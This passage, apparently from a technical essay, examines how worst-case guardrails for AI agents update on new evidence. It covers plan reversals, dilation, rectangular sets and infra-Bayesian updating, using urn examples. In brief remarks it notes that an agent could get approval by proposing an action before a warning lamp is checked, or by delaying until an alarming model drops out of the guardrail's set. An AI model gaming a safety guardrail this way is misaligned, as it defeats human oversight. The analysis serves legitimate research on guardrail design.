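where κ measures the fear of misspecification. At κ = 1, the figures for A, B and C rise from 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20 to about 0.017, 0.034 and 0.295. No reweighting of the three models could produce an estimate above 0.20. Taking the worst case gives 0.295, while averaging with the posterior weights gives 0.0499, just under the threshold. Designers can therefore worry that all their models are wrong and still average over them.

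Statisticians have reached similar formulas. Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, starts with a model combined with every possible prior and adds all distributions within a fixed relative-entropy radius. The best decisions then minimise the worst-case expected value of an exponential transformation of the loss. The transformation accounts for misspecification, and the search for the least favourable prior accounts for ambiguity. In *Misspecification Averse Estimation* (2026), the best estimators are Bayes rules with an exponentially tilted likelihood, and the researcher can exempt some assumptions from doubt.

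Choosing the radius is the hard part for a guardrail. A radius of 0.105 allows C's harm probability to double from 0.20 to 0.40. The same radius allows a probability of 0.01 to rise to about 0.083, so a guardrail that used the worst case would reject an action whose harm probability is 0.01 under every one of its models. It would permit that action only if the radius were below about 0.041. Past data can show that some radii are too small, but not that a radius is large enough for a kind of failure that has not happened yet.

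## New evidence and plans that reverse

A guardrail checks proposals one after another, and new evidence arrives between checks. Bayes' rule determines how to update a single probability distribution on that evidence, but there are several ways to update a credal set. Under the worst-case rule, any of them can lead an agent to abandon a plan it had judged best, even when it had foreseen that it might learn this evidence.

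### Two ways to update a set

Prior-by-prior updating applies Bayes' rule to every member of the credal set K. After the agent learns that an event E has happened, the new set is

K given E = all the distributions P(· | E), for P in K with P(E) above 0.

The main alternative is maximum-likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. It keeps only the members of K that gave E the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to each.

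Suppose someone draws a ball from the three-colour urn, with its 30 black balls and 60 red or yellow ones, and tells you only that it isn't yellow.

| Red balls | Yellow balls | Chance of "not yellow" | Black, given "not yellow" | Red, given "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Prior-by-prior updating keeps all three rows and everything in between, so the probability of black now lies anywhere from 1/3 to 1. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the last row. After one draw, you would be certain that the urn never contained a yellow ball, which is a strong conclusion from so little evidence. According to *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (2022), this rule can lead to unreliable inferences, but prior-by-prior updating may be too conservative and often makes learning ineffective.

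Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, concedes that it can seem extreme to keep a distribution that gave the evidence a very small probability. She argues that a cautious person would not reject a distribution without being sure that it is wrong. She also derives the rule from an axiom. If you would be indifferent between an act f and a constant act y once you knew E, then in advance you should be indifferent between y and an act that gives f if E happens and y if it doesn't.

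To see why this leads to prior-by-prior updating, write y for the utility of the constant act as well. Under a distribution P, the combined act is worth

P(E) × (expected utility of f given E) + (1 − P(E)) × y.

If the lowest expected utility of f given E is y, no distribution brings the total below y, and at least one makes it exactly y. But if you had discarded a distribution under which f does worse than y given E, that distribution would still count in advance and bring the total below y. So as long as every member of K gives E a positive probability, the axiom doesn't allow you to discard any of them. *Conditional preferences and updating* (Wang 2003) gives another derivation and calls the method the generalized Bayes rule.

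Maximum-likelihood updating has a pessimistic rationale too. Pires explains that it amounts to assuming that the best possible outcome would have followed if E had not happened, so learning E is a disappointment. A pessimist who assumes this uses the distributions that make E most probable.

There are also rules in between. In *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, Kovach (2021) keeps the distributions that made the evidence likely enough, and the threshold can depend on the evidence. In *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, Cheng (2019) instead shrinks the whole set towards the members with the highest likelihood.

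The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues resembles Kovach's rule. It conditions each model's forecast of harm on the data, as in prior-by-prior updating, and η is the threshold for keeping a model. If all models start with equal weight, η = 1 leaves only a model that predicted the data best, as in maximum-likelihood updating. With a finite list of models, an η close enough to 0 leaves every model that the data have not ruled out.

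### The reversal

Now suppose the colour of the ball determines whether an AI agent's action does harm. If the ball is yellow, nothing happens. Otherwise the agent must choose between option d, which does harm if the ball is black, and option u, which does harm if it is red. The agent will learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing, and its goal is to minimise the worst-case bound.

| Option | Bound in advance | Bound after "not yellow", prior by prior | Bound after "not yellow", maximum likelihood |
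|---|---|---|---|
| d (harm on black) | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| u (harm on red) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Before the draw, d has a known harm probability of 1/3, while u's could be as high as 2/3, so the agent plans to choose d. The agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates prior by prior, d's upper bound rises to 1, because the urn may contain no red balls and the ball would then have to be black. The upper bound for u stays at 2/3, so the agent switches to u.

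The agent had already planned for this news, since it needed a plan only for the case in which the ball wasn't yellow. Learning "not yellow" divides the probabilities of black and red by the same number, so under any single distribution, whichever was larger before is still larger. An expected utility maximiser would therefore never switch. The worst-case agent switches to u because it evaluates d with a different distribution once yellow is ruled out. Before the news, d's risk was 1/3 for every mix of balls, but afterwards it depends on the mix, and the agent uses the worst one.

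The switch also raises the worst-case risk as assessed from the start. Choosing d whenever the ball isn't yellow has a 1/3 chance of doing harm, whereas for u the chance could be as high as 2/3. The agent ends up with a policy whose worst-case bound is twice that of its plan, even though each choice was cautious given what it knew at the time.

A guardrail with a fixed threshold can also approve a plan and later reject it. With c = 0.4, it would approve the plan to choose d. After evidence that the ball isn't yellow, it would reject both d, whose bound is now 1, and u, whose bound is now 2/3. If the approved plan is a surgical operation and the evidence arrives halfway through, stopping may be more dangerous than either option.

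### Paying for a plan and then dropping it

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use the same reversal to show how an agent can end up with an outcome worse in every state than one it could have had. Suppose avoiding harm is worth 10 and harm is worth 0. The agent can commit to u now for free, or pay a fee of 1 to keep both options open until it learns whether the ball is yellow.

| Course of action | If black | If red | If yellow |
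|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to u at once | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Pay 1, then choose d (the plan) | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| Pay 1, then choose u (what happens) | 9 | −1 | 9 |

1. In advance, committing to u has a lowest expected value of 10/3, or about 3.33. Paying the fee and then choosing d has a value of 20/3 − 1, or about 5.67, whatever the mix. The agent pays.
2. If the ball is not yellow, choosing d now has a lowest expected value of −1, and choosing u has one of about 2.33. The agent chooses u.

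The agent has paid for an option it doesn't use, so whatever the colour of the ball, it is worse off by 1 than if it had committed to u at the start. The fee could be larger, because the agent judges in advance that any fee below 3.33 is worth paying.

This happens only to an agent that doesn't foresee the switch, since one that did would commit to u and save the fee. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi defends theories of ambiguity against most of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticisms, but agrees that acting without such foresight cannot count as rational, because it can lead to outcomes that are worse in every state.

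A step-by-step guardrail is naive in this sense. The one that Bengio and colleagues tested computes a bound for each action as it comes up, without accounting for which later actions it will block. If a proposal's value depends on later steps, the guardrail can approve expensive preparations for a plan and then block the plan.

### Why a better updating rule won't help

Maximum-likelihood updating avoids the reversal in this example. Using it amounts to assuming that yellow would have brought the best possible outcome, which is true here. But suppose that yellow always brings harm. Before the agent learns anything, u does harm on red or yellow, which has a known probability of 2/3, and d does harm on black or yellow, which could have a probability as high as 1. The agent therefore plans to choose u. After it learns "not yellow", its choice is the same as in the first example, with d harmful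 on black and u harmful on red. Maximum-likelihood updating gives bounds of 1/3 for d and 2/3 for u, so the agent switches to d. Prior-by-prior updating gives bounds of 1 for d and 2/3 for u, so the agent keeps to its plan.

Any other updating rule that depends only on what can still happen must also fail in one of the two problems. The problems are identical after "not yellow", so the agent must make the same choice in both, although it had planned different ones. Those plans are the usual Ellsberg choices, with the absence of harm in place of a prize.

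Two principles conflict here. Dynamic consistency requires that a plan judged best in advance still be judged best when the time comes to carry it out. Consequentialism, in decision theory, requires that a choice depend only on what can still happen, not on past options or on branches that are no longer possible. Together they amount to the sure-thing principle.

For the proof, take two acts f and g that agree outside an event E. Let f′ and g′ be the same acts with a different common part outside E. Suppose the person prefers f to g in advance.

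1. By dynamic consistency, the person still prefers f to g after learning E.
2. Within E, f′ is identical to f and g′ to g. By consequentialism, the person therefore prefers f′ to g′ after learning E.
3. By dynamic consistency again, the person must already have preferred f′ to g′ in advance, since otherwise learning E would have reversed the ranking.

So the common part outside E makes no difference to the preference, which is the sure-thing principle. Conversely, suppose someone accepts the sure-thing principle. They can then define their preference after E as their preference in advance between acts that agree outside E. This preference doesn't depend on what the acts share outside E, so the definition satisfies consequentialism, and the later preference matches the earlier one by construction. For an expected utility maximiser, this definition leads to Bayes' rule.

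Siniscalchi calls the conflict essentially a folk theorem, meaning that specialists knew the result before anyone wrote it down in full. Ghirardato (2002) proved it formally in Savage's setting in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*. The argument also assumes that people value a plan only by the outcome it produces in each state, so a plan is exactly as good as the one-off act with the same outcomes. Hill (2018) observes in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* that critics have used the conflict against the whole literature on ambiguity.

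Anyone who makes the Ellsberg choices must therefore violate consequentialism or dynamic consistency in some problems, though not necessarily in all. The proposed repairs differ in what they give up. The problem also arises in statistical practice. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) finds that in treatment choice, rules that minimise the largest regret can prescribe actions that are hard to justify once the data have arrived.

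Bewley's unanimity rule, which gives up completeness instead of independence, avoids the conflict. In the urn, neither d nor u is better under every mix, before or after the news. If d is the status quo, an agent with Bewley's inertia keeps it. In *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, Beissner and Zierhut (2019) prove a similar result: traders with Bewley's preferences can carry out their original plans if they update prior by prior and the market is rich enough. The reversal thus comes from combining a credal set with a rule that ranks every pair of options by the worst case.

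### Which principle do people give up?

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, ran an experiment in Rotterdam with 157 subjects. They first tested who was averse to ambiguity, using a bag of 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow in unknown proportion. A winning bet paid €10. Betting on red gave slightly worse odds on average, which lowered expected winnings by 5 cents.

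A second bag held 200 numbered cards. The odd and the even cards had the same mix of colours, again with 33 red cards out of each 100. Subjects chose one colour to bet on if the winning card was odd and one if it was even. This let them hedge, because betting on blue for odd and yellow for even gave exactly 67 winning cards, however many were blue, whereas betting on red both times gave 66.

The subjects then learned whether the winning card was odd or even, which removed the hedge, and chose again. If the card was odd, a bet on blue had unknown odds, while red still had a known chance of 33%. Dynamic consistency required the subject to stay with blue, but consequentialism required the same choice as in the first bag, which for an ambiguity-averse subject was red.

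| Attitude in the first bag | Subjects | Violated dynamic consistency | Violated consequentialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to ambiguity | 51 | 47% | 26% |
| Neutral | 66 | 21% | 21% |

Among the ambiguity-averse subjects who had hedged, 77% switched to red and 18% kept to their plan. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that theories of how people behave should give up dynamic consistency. An earlier experiment by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012) also found evidence against dynamic consistency, although its subjects only imagined receiving the information.

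The 47% is probably an underestimate of how often ambiguity aversion leads people to change their plans. Nineteen ambiguity-averse subjects appeared to satisfy both principles, but eighteen of them had bet on red both times, passing up a hedge with better odds. They had no hedge to lose, so they had no reason to switch after the news. If such choices don't count as evidence of dynamic consistency, only about 18% of the ambiguity-averse subjects satisfied it.

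However, the subjects did not know they would choose a second time, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have foreseen their own switch. Very little money was also at stake, and the test of consequentialism depends on subjects having regarded the two bags as alike.

### When any answer makes things worse

In the urn, the agent might have learned that the ball was yellow, which would have been good news. Sometimes, though, every possible answer to a question raises the worst-case bound. This can happen through dilation, in which the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the answer is. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993.

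Suppose an action does harm if a fair coin lands heads, so that its bound is 1/2. A second event F has a wholly unknown probability q, anywhere from 0 to 1, and does not depend on the coin. The agent learns only whether the coin "matches" F, which means that the coin landed heads and F happened, or it landed tails and F didn't. Then:

- P(match) = ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½
- P(heads | match) = ½q ÷ ½ = q
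- P(heads | no match) = ½(1 − q) ÷ ½ = 1 − q

Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of harm after either answer could be too. The bound rises from 1/2 to 1 whether or not the coin matches. With c = 0.6, the guardrail permits the action now but is certain to reject it later, and everyone can see this in advance.

An instrument that may be faulty can produce the same structure. A valve is open with probability 1/2, and an open valve does harm. A warning lamp shows the valve's position, but nobody knows whether the installer wired it correctly or in reverse. When the lamp is on, the valve is open if the wiring is correct and closed if it is reversed. An unlit lamp is just as ambiguous. Dilation also happens at lower risks. If an open valve does harm only 8% of the time, looking at the lamp raises the bound from 0.04 to 0.08, so a guardrail with c = 0.05 switches from allowing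 the action to blocking it.

Each of the two later bounds is defensible on its own, since a lamp that is on might mean an open valve. But no single value of q supports both. The bound after a match comes from q = 1, under which the absence of a match would prove the action safe, and the bound after no match comes from q = 0, under which a match would prove it safe. An averaging guardrail can't make this mistake, because its possible later estimates, weighted by the probability it assigns to each answer, must average to its present one. If it takes q to be 0.7, its estimate rises to 0.7 after a match and falls to 0.3 otherwise.

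Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. An agent that wants the guardrail's approval would do better to propose the action before anyone looks at the lamp.

Discarding models that predicted the evidence badly does not help here. Every value of q gave a match probability 1/2, so maximum-likelihood updating keeps them all. Likewise, if each value of q is a separate model in the guardrail, the posterior weights don't change, and no model drops below η.

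Maximum-likelihood updating does help in the urn, where it keeps the probability of black at 1/3. Beissner and Zierhut prove that it always stops ambiguity from spreading in this way to previously unambiguous events. But their definition of an unambiguous event is strict, requiring that the uncertainty inside the event can vary independently of the uncertainty outside it. The coin example doesn't meet this requirement, because the same q applies after heads and after tails. Beissner and Zierhut also prove that, for Bewley's preferences, no updating rule based on Bayes' rule can guarantee both that ambiguity never spreads and that plans never change.

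### Rebuilding the set from new data

In practice, designers may build a new set around the latest estimate each time data arrive, instead of updating the original set, and this can also reverse a plan. Yanç (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, gives an example with a good state and a bad one. The credal set initially puts the probability of the good state between 0.3 and 0.7. A favourable signal then arrives, four times as likely in the good state as in the bad one. A risky option pays 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and a safe option always pays 0.3, so the risky option is worth taking only if the good state has a probability of at least 0.65.

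| Set after the signal | Probability of the good state | Bound on the bad state | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old set, updated prior by prior | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.37 | Safe |
| New set, built around the estimate of 0.8 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.30 | Risky |

Someone who expects to update the old set will plan to choose the safe option after a favourable signal. When the signal comes, they build the new set instead and choose the risky option. Both calculations correctly use Bayes' rule to raise the central estimate from 0.5 to 0.8.

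The sets differ because Bayes' rule adds the same amount to the log-odds of every member. Prior-by-prior updating therefore moves the set along the log-odds scale without changing its width, while the rebuilt set is narrower. Yanç proves that when evidence can be of any strength, a rebuilt set must keep exactly the same shape on this scale to always agree with the updated one. A set that closes in on the truth as data accumulate cannot keep its shape, so designers who want their credal set to shrink with experience have to accept that it will sometimes disagree with the set that justified an earlier plan.

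Bengio and colleagues' plausible set is the rebuilt kind. The guardrail selects it again from the posterior weights at every step, so it can regain models it had dropped. In the three-model example, setting η to 0.2 excluded model C and lowered the bound to 0.02. Suppose the next observation is three times as probable under C as under A or B. The weights of A, B and C become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and C passes the test. If the models' harm estimates haven't changed, the bound returns to 0.20, far above the threshold of 0.05, and the guardrail rejects an action it permitted one step earlier.

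This is safer than dropping models permanently, since a run of misleading data could then exclude the true model for good. But it also means that approval for a plan lasts only until the next observation, and that an agent can gain by waiting. If C's weight drifts back and forth across the cut-off, the agent can delay its proposal until C is out of the set. The guarantee covers this tactic when η is low enough, but not at more practical settings.

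## Three repairs for dynamic inconsistency and their costs

An agent that follows the worst-case rule can make a plan and then drop it on hearing news it had foreseen. According to Siniscalchi, a theory can fully achieve only two of three goals: covering every attitude to ambiguity, keeping dynamic consistency, and keeping consequentialism. One can therefore repair the rule by allowing only certain credal sets, letting the agent's beliefs depend on its plan, or having the agent foresee its own changes of plan and work around them.

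### Restricting the credal set

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, kept both principles and worked out which credal sets allow them. They call these sets rectangular. In a rectangular set, any prediction about the next step may be combined with any prediction about what follows. If the agent will learn whether an event E has happened, K is rectangular when it contains every distribution of the form

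α · P₁ + (1 − α) · P₂,

where α is any probability that K gives to E, P₁ is any member of K updated on E, and P₂ is any member updated on "not E". The three parts may come from three different members of K.

Consistency follows because α, P₁ and P₂ can be chosen independently. One can therefore find a plan's lowest expected utility by working backwards: take the lowest value after E, the lowest value after "not E", and then the α that puts the most weight on the lower of the two. If one plan is at least as good as another both after E and after "not E", it must also be at least as good in advance. Epstein and Schneider also prove the converse, that an agent who follows maxmin at every stage and never switches plans must have a rectangular set and update prior by prior.

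Most credal sets aren't rectangular, but each has a rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. To build the hull, one combines the one-step predictions of the original set's members in every possible way. Suppose a plan has two steps, and two models disagree about which step is dangerous.

| Model | Harm at step one | Harm at step two, if none at step one | Harm from the whole plan |
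|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Step one from model 1, step two from model 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Step one from model 2, step two from model 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plan's risk is 0.10 under both original models, so a guardrail with c = 0.15 would approve it. The hull also contains a model in which both steps are dangerous, with a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so a guardrail that used the hull would reject the plan. The gap grows with the length of the plan. With ten steps and ten models, each assigning a risk of 0.10 to a different step, the plan's risk is 0.10 under every original model, but the highest risk in the hull is about 0.65.

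Whether the added models are credible depends on the source of the danger. If the original models disagree about which of two valves is faulty, and everyone knows that only one is, an added model that combines them describes a plant that doesn't exist. If the danger comes from an opponent who can choose afresh at each step, the combined model describes a realistic threat. Epstein and Schneider's simplest example of a natural rectangular set is like the second case, because a quantity rises or falls by one unit in each period and its probability of rising can be anywhere in a fixed range each time.

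A set of all distributions within a given relative-entropy radius of a reference model isn't rectangular either. The radius limits the total departure from the reference model, but the hull allows the worst case to use that full limit again at every step. Epstein and Schneider reply that the set an agent uses for choosing need not be the set of models it considers possible. The hull adds only what the agent needs to reason backwards, so an agent can use the 0.19 without believing it. That answer is fair for a theory of choice but less helpful for a guardrail. If 0.19 is not the risk under any plausible model, it is unclear why anyone should compare it with a limit on acceptable risk.

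In the three-colour urn, the hull even includes probabilities that contradict known facts. Suppose again that the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. The probability of "not yellow" can be anything from 1/3 to 1, and so can the probability of black given "not yellow". In the hull, the probability of black therefore ranges from 1/9 to 1, although everyone knows it is 1/3. The agent no longer reverses its plan, but only because it no longer makes the Ellsberg choices. Epstein and Schneider concede that consistency is problematic in this case, but maintain that it is natural in the usual models of macroeconomics and finance.

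Ceron and Vergopoulos defend the hull with dynamic versions of the axioms of consistency and caution. In their example, an urn of 100 balls has as many red balls as yellow and as many blue as pink, so a bet on "blue or yellow" wins with probability exactly 1/2. The agent will learn whether the ball drawn is red or blue, or instead yellow or pink. After either answer, the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, which is another case of dilation. The hull gives the bet this wide range from the start, so the agent prefers a sure payment of half the prize both before and after the news. Ceron and Vergopoulos see this as acknowledging an ambiguity that the original set hides. But every distribution that fits the evidence gives the bet and the sure payment the same expected value, so their agent must give up the ordinary axiom of consistency, which would require indifference. Similarly,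 a guardrail that will check a warning lamp with unknown wiring would raise its bound from 0.04 to 0.08 before checking.

Lim shows that taking the worst case separately after each possible result amounts to using the rectangular hull, and gives an example in which better data make the problem worse. Officials must decide whether to approve a policy whose effect in a study population is −2 or 2, with equal probability. The effect in the target population may differ from that by up to 1, and they believe it averages zero across the two cases. It therefore averages t in the good case and −t in the bad case, for some t between 1 and 3. The data identify the right case with probability p. Judged before the data arrive, always approving the policy has an expected loss of 0 for every t. An analyst who takes the worst case after each result uses t = 3 after bad news and t = 1 after good news, and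 calculates an expected loss of 2p − 1 for the same rule, which rises from 0 if the data are worthless to 1 if they are perfect.

The error is treating t as both 3 and 1 when it is a single number. Lim recommends judging each result separately only when this adds no new beliefs about the policy's effect. Roughly, the ambiguity must concern only what the data could never settle, and cases must not be linked the way t and −t are.

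Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, consider a person who follows the smooth model with a smooth, concave φ and will learn which of two events has happened. Apart from some trivial cases, the person can satisfy both principles only if there is no ambiguity about which event will happen, there is none about what follows, or φ is exponential. In the exponential case, models that give an event different probabilities must also lead to the same ranking of bets once it has happened. The exponential estimate of harm is therefore not automatically consistent.

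### Letting beliefs depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep dynamic consistency for any credal set K. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to some members of K and discards the others. Which ones it discards depends on the plan it made and the options it had. They require that if plan g was best in advance and event E then happens, g must still be at least as good as every available plan that agrees with g outside E.

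In the urn example, d does harm on black and u does harm on red. If yellow is harmless, the agent plans to choose d but switches to u after learning "not yellow", because of the mixes with few red balls. If it discards every mix with fewer than 15 red balls, both options have a bound of 2/3 and it can stay with d. If it could also toss a coin between d and u, for a known risk of 1/2, it would have to discard every mix with fewer than 30 red balls to stay with d. If yellow always brings harm, the agent plans to choose u and can stay with it without discarding any mixes.

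Discarding the most alarming mixes just as they become relevant is less reckless than it looks. An urn without red balls has 60 yellow ones, so the agent is less likely to reach this point with that urn. Assessed from the start, d has a risk of 1/3 whatever the mix.

With only these two options, the agent could avoid plan-dependent beliefs by always treating black and red as equally likely after the news. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this fails once a suitable third option is available. Suppose the third option has a known 0.47 chance of harm if the ball isn't yellow, and otherwise gives the same result as the others. It is not the best plan in either problem. To keep to d after the news, the agent must put the probability of black at 0.47 or less, but to keep to u, the agent must put it at 0.53 or more, so no single set of beliefs can meet both conditions.

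Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such an agent lets sunk costs affect its choices. In their example, recast in terms of harm, avoiding harm is worth 10, and a yellow ball brings harm unless the agent has paid S for protection. With S = 3, the lowest expected values are as follows.

| | Then choose u | Then choose d |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3.33 | 0 |
| Protection for S = 3 | 0.33 | 3.67 |

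The agent pays for protection and plans to choose d. If S rises above 10/3, it doesn't pay and plans to choose u. Suppose it then learns that the ball isn't yellow. Protection against yellow no longer matters and any fee has already been paid, so the choice between d and u is the same in both cases. Yet the agent chooses d if it has paid and u if it hasn't.

Siniscalchi doesn't find the example compelling. The fee affects the later choice only by determining which plan is best. The same difference appears at S = 0 between what the agent would do with and without protection. Anyone who gives up consequentialism intends later choices to depend on the plan, so this dependence is unsurprising.

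But Siniscalchi has an objection of his own. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black, at most 30 are red and the rest are yellow. You will learn whether the ball drawn is yellow, and if it isn't, you bet on black or red. If yellow also wins, planning to bet on red gives you a known 2/3 chance of winning, and no other plan has a better worst case. To stay with red after learning "not yellow", you have to discard every possible mix of balls except the one with equal numbers of black and red. If yellow loses, the best plan is to bet on black, and you can keep every mix. You have the same information in both cases, but you end up with no ambiguity in the first and plenty in the second. This is hard to reconcile with Ellsberg's view that ambiguity depends on the amount and quality of one's information, because whether yellow wins is not evidence about the number of red balls.

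### Keeping the value of what didn't happen

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of worst-case reasoning for AI agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, keeps plans consistent without discarding any models. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a simple statement of its update. Each member of the agent's set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. It gives a plan with utilities f the value

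λ · E_μ[f] + b.

In an ordinary credal set, every member has λ = 1 and b = 0. When E happens, the agent restricts each distribution to E without scaling it back up to 1, and adds the plan's expected utility outside E to b. A final rescaling applies equally to all members, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose that in the urn example, avoiding harm has utility 1 and yellow is harmless. After we learn "not yellow", the offset is the probability of yellow under the mix before that update.

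| Red balls | Weight on black | Weight on red | Offset | Value of d | Value of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The lowest value is 2/3 for d and 1/3 for u, as it was before the news, so the agent still chooses d. If yellow brings harm, every offset is 0. The lowest values are then 0 for d and 1/3 for u, and the agent keeps its plan to choose u.

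Gilboa and Schmeidler's work on updating had already included an equivalent rule, which Kosoy and Appel combined with a theory of learning. The rule gives up consequentialism, because the choice after "not yellow" depends on what the agent would have received if the ball had been yellow. It would therefore reproduce the sunk-cost behaviour. The updated set is also no longer an ordinary credal set, since the agent needs the offsets as well as the distributions. Savochkin and colleagues note that preferences that stay consistent with an earlier maxmin ranking usually stop being maxmin preferences after the news. Hanany and Klibanoff avoid this because they require only that the chosen plan stay best, whereas the offsets preserve the whole ranking of plans.

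Besides providing consistency, infra-Bayesianism is also meant to handle worlds too complicated for any model on the agent's list to be exactly right, where the guarantee of Bengio and colleagues fails. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest to the worst case, so it can be true without being complete. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that cover the results of only one recommended action in each situation and predict only that a certain average will be high enough.

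*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains why the problem is especially hard when the world contains other agents. If two players each assume the other's strategy comes from a certain list, a strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it. At least one player then faces an opponent whose strategy their models don't include.

Kosoy and Pathak study a repeated game with partial hypotheses of this kind. In each round, the learner picks an option, an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for it, and the learner sees the result. The learner knows the list of hypotheses but not which one is true. Its regret after T rounds is

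T × (the best guaranteed average reward under the true hypothesis) − (its expected total reward).

Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner for one class of these games, in which rewards and constraints are linear. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. No learner can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard and so probably have no efficient learner.

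These results set a standard that suits the worst-case rule, since the learner has to match only what the truth guarantees, but they don't guarantee safety. In a simpler version of the algorithm, the learner starts with a narrow range of expected results for each option and widens it when the average result falls outside. If it has no workable prediction for an option, it tries that option to learn more. This is reasonable when a bad round loses only a little reward, but a guardrail can't allow catastrophes in order to learn about them.

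Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. In an environment with unknown odds, its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents. It also chose the more profitable option in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a visible thousand dollars. In these tests, one decision didn't change the situation for the next, so they give little evidence about how the method would handle a long plan.

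### Planning around the switch

Siniscalchi's own approach keeps consequentialism and lets the agent's preferences change. The agent predicts what it will choose after each piece of news, treats those choices as fixed, and picks the best plan that it would carry out. Economists call this consistent planning, which goes back to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s. Such an agent never pays for a plan that it will later drop.

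However, such an agent may refuse free information. Suppose yellow is harmless, and the agent can either choose between d and u now or first find out whether the ball is yellow. If it chooses now, it takes d, which has a known risk of 1/3. If it finds out first, it will take u after "not yellow", and the risk bound for that plan, judged from the present, is 2/3. The agent therefore prefers not to find out, and if avoiding harm is worth 10, it would give up as much as 10/3 to stay ignorant.

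Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this irrational. Theorists introduced ambiguity to represent a lack of reliable information, so information should be at least as valuable under ambiguity as under known odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that people sometimes have good reasons to restrict their own future choices. A player in a game may do it to influence an opponent, and a smoker may flush away cigarettes because the craving is physical. But an ambiguity-averse agent is protecting itself from its own way of reasoning, which it can change if it doesn't like where that reasoning will lead.

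Siniscalchi replies that the example confuses a dislike of information with a preference for commitment. An agent that declines to look ensures that it can carry out its preferred plan, and it values that ability. If it could commit to any plan in advance, information could never make it worse off, because it could always commit to ignoring what it learned. Choosing ignorance here therefore doesn't prove that the agent dislikes information, just as choosing an even chance of 10 or 0 over a sure 2 doesn't prove that it loves risk, since the gamble has a higher expected payoff.

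In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, information would be worthless even with commitment, since d and u have the same result on yellow. Siniscalchi makes information useful by changing the example so that u avoids harm on black or yellow and d avoids it only on red. Without information, the best option is u, with a lowest expected value of 10/3. An agent that could learn whether the ball was yellow and commit in advance would choose u on yellow and d otherwise, which raises the lowest expected value to 20/3. An agent that can't commit knows that it will choose u in both cases, so the information is worth nothing to it.

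This reply explains the refusal, but refusing can still do harm. A guardrail that planned this way would avoid looking at the lamp with unknown wiring, because looking is certain to raise its bound. Siniscalchi defends people who have reconsidered their preferences and are still content with them, arguing that a theorist's disapproval is then just another preference. A guardrail's designers can't use that defence, because they choose its preferences. They could let the guardrail commit to its plan, but following the plan after the news arrives would mean giving up consequentialism. Or they could decide separately which tests to run, so that the guardrail doesn't control what it learns.

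It is harder to say how often people refuse information for this reason. In the Rotterdam experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, many ambiguity-averse subjects switched their choices after receiving news, but no subject could decline it.

### Does the decision tree fit?

Hill argues that the conflict between dynamic consistency and ambiguity aversion comes from using the wrong decision tree. Dynamic consistency concerns the contingencies a person plans for, so it should apply to the news the person expects, which may differ from the news in the theorist's tree. In Hill's example, an investor considers bets on a new drug that may perform regularly, well or badly. The investor knows only that the probability of regular performance is 1/3, so the bets have the same structure as those on the three-colour urn. The usual argument assumes that the investor expects to learn only whether the performance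 is bad.

But the investor may also think that the company could announce nothing. The investor then has three contingencies to plan for: "bad", "not bad" and silence. The investor can prefer one bet after "not bad" and the other after silence. Since these later preferences disagree, consistency doesn't determine which bet to prefer now. Hill gives a credal set with which the investor makes the Ellsberg choices and still satisfies consistency across the contingencies the investor has in mind.

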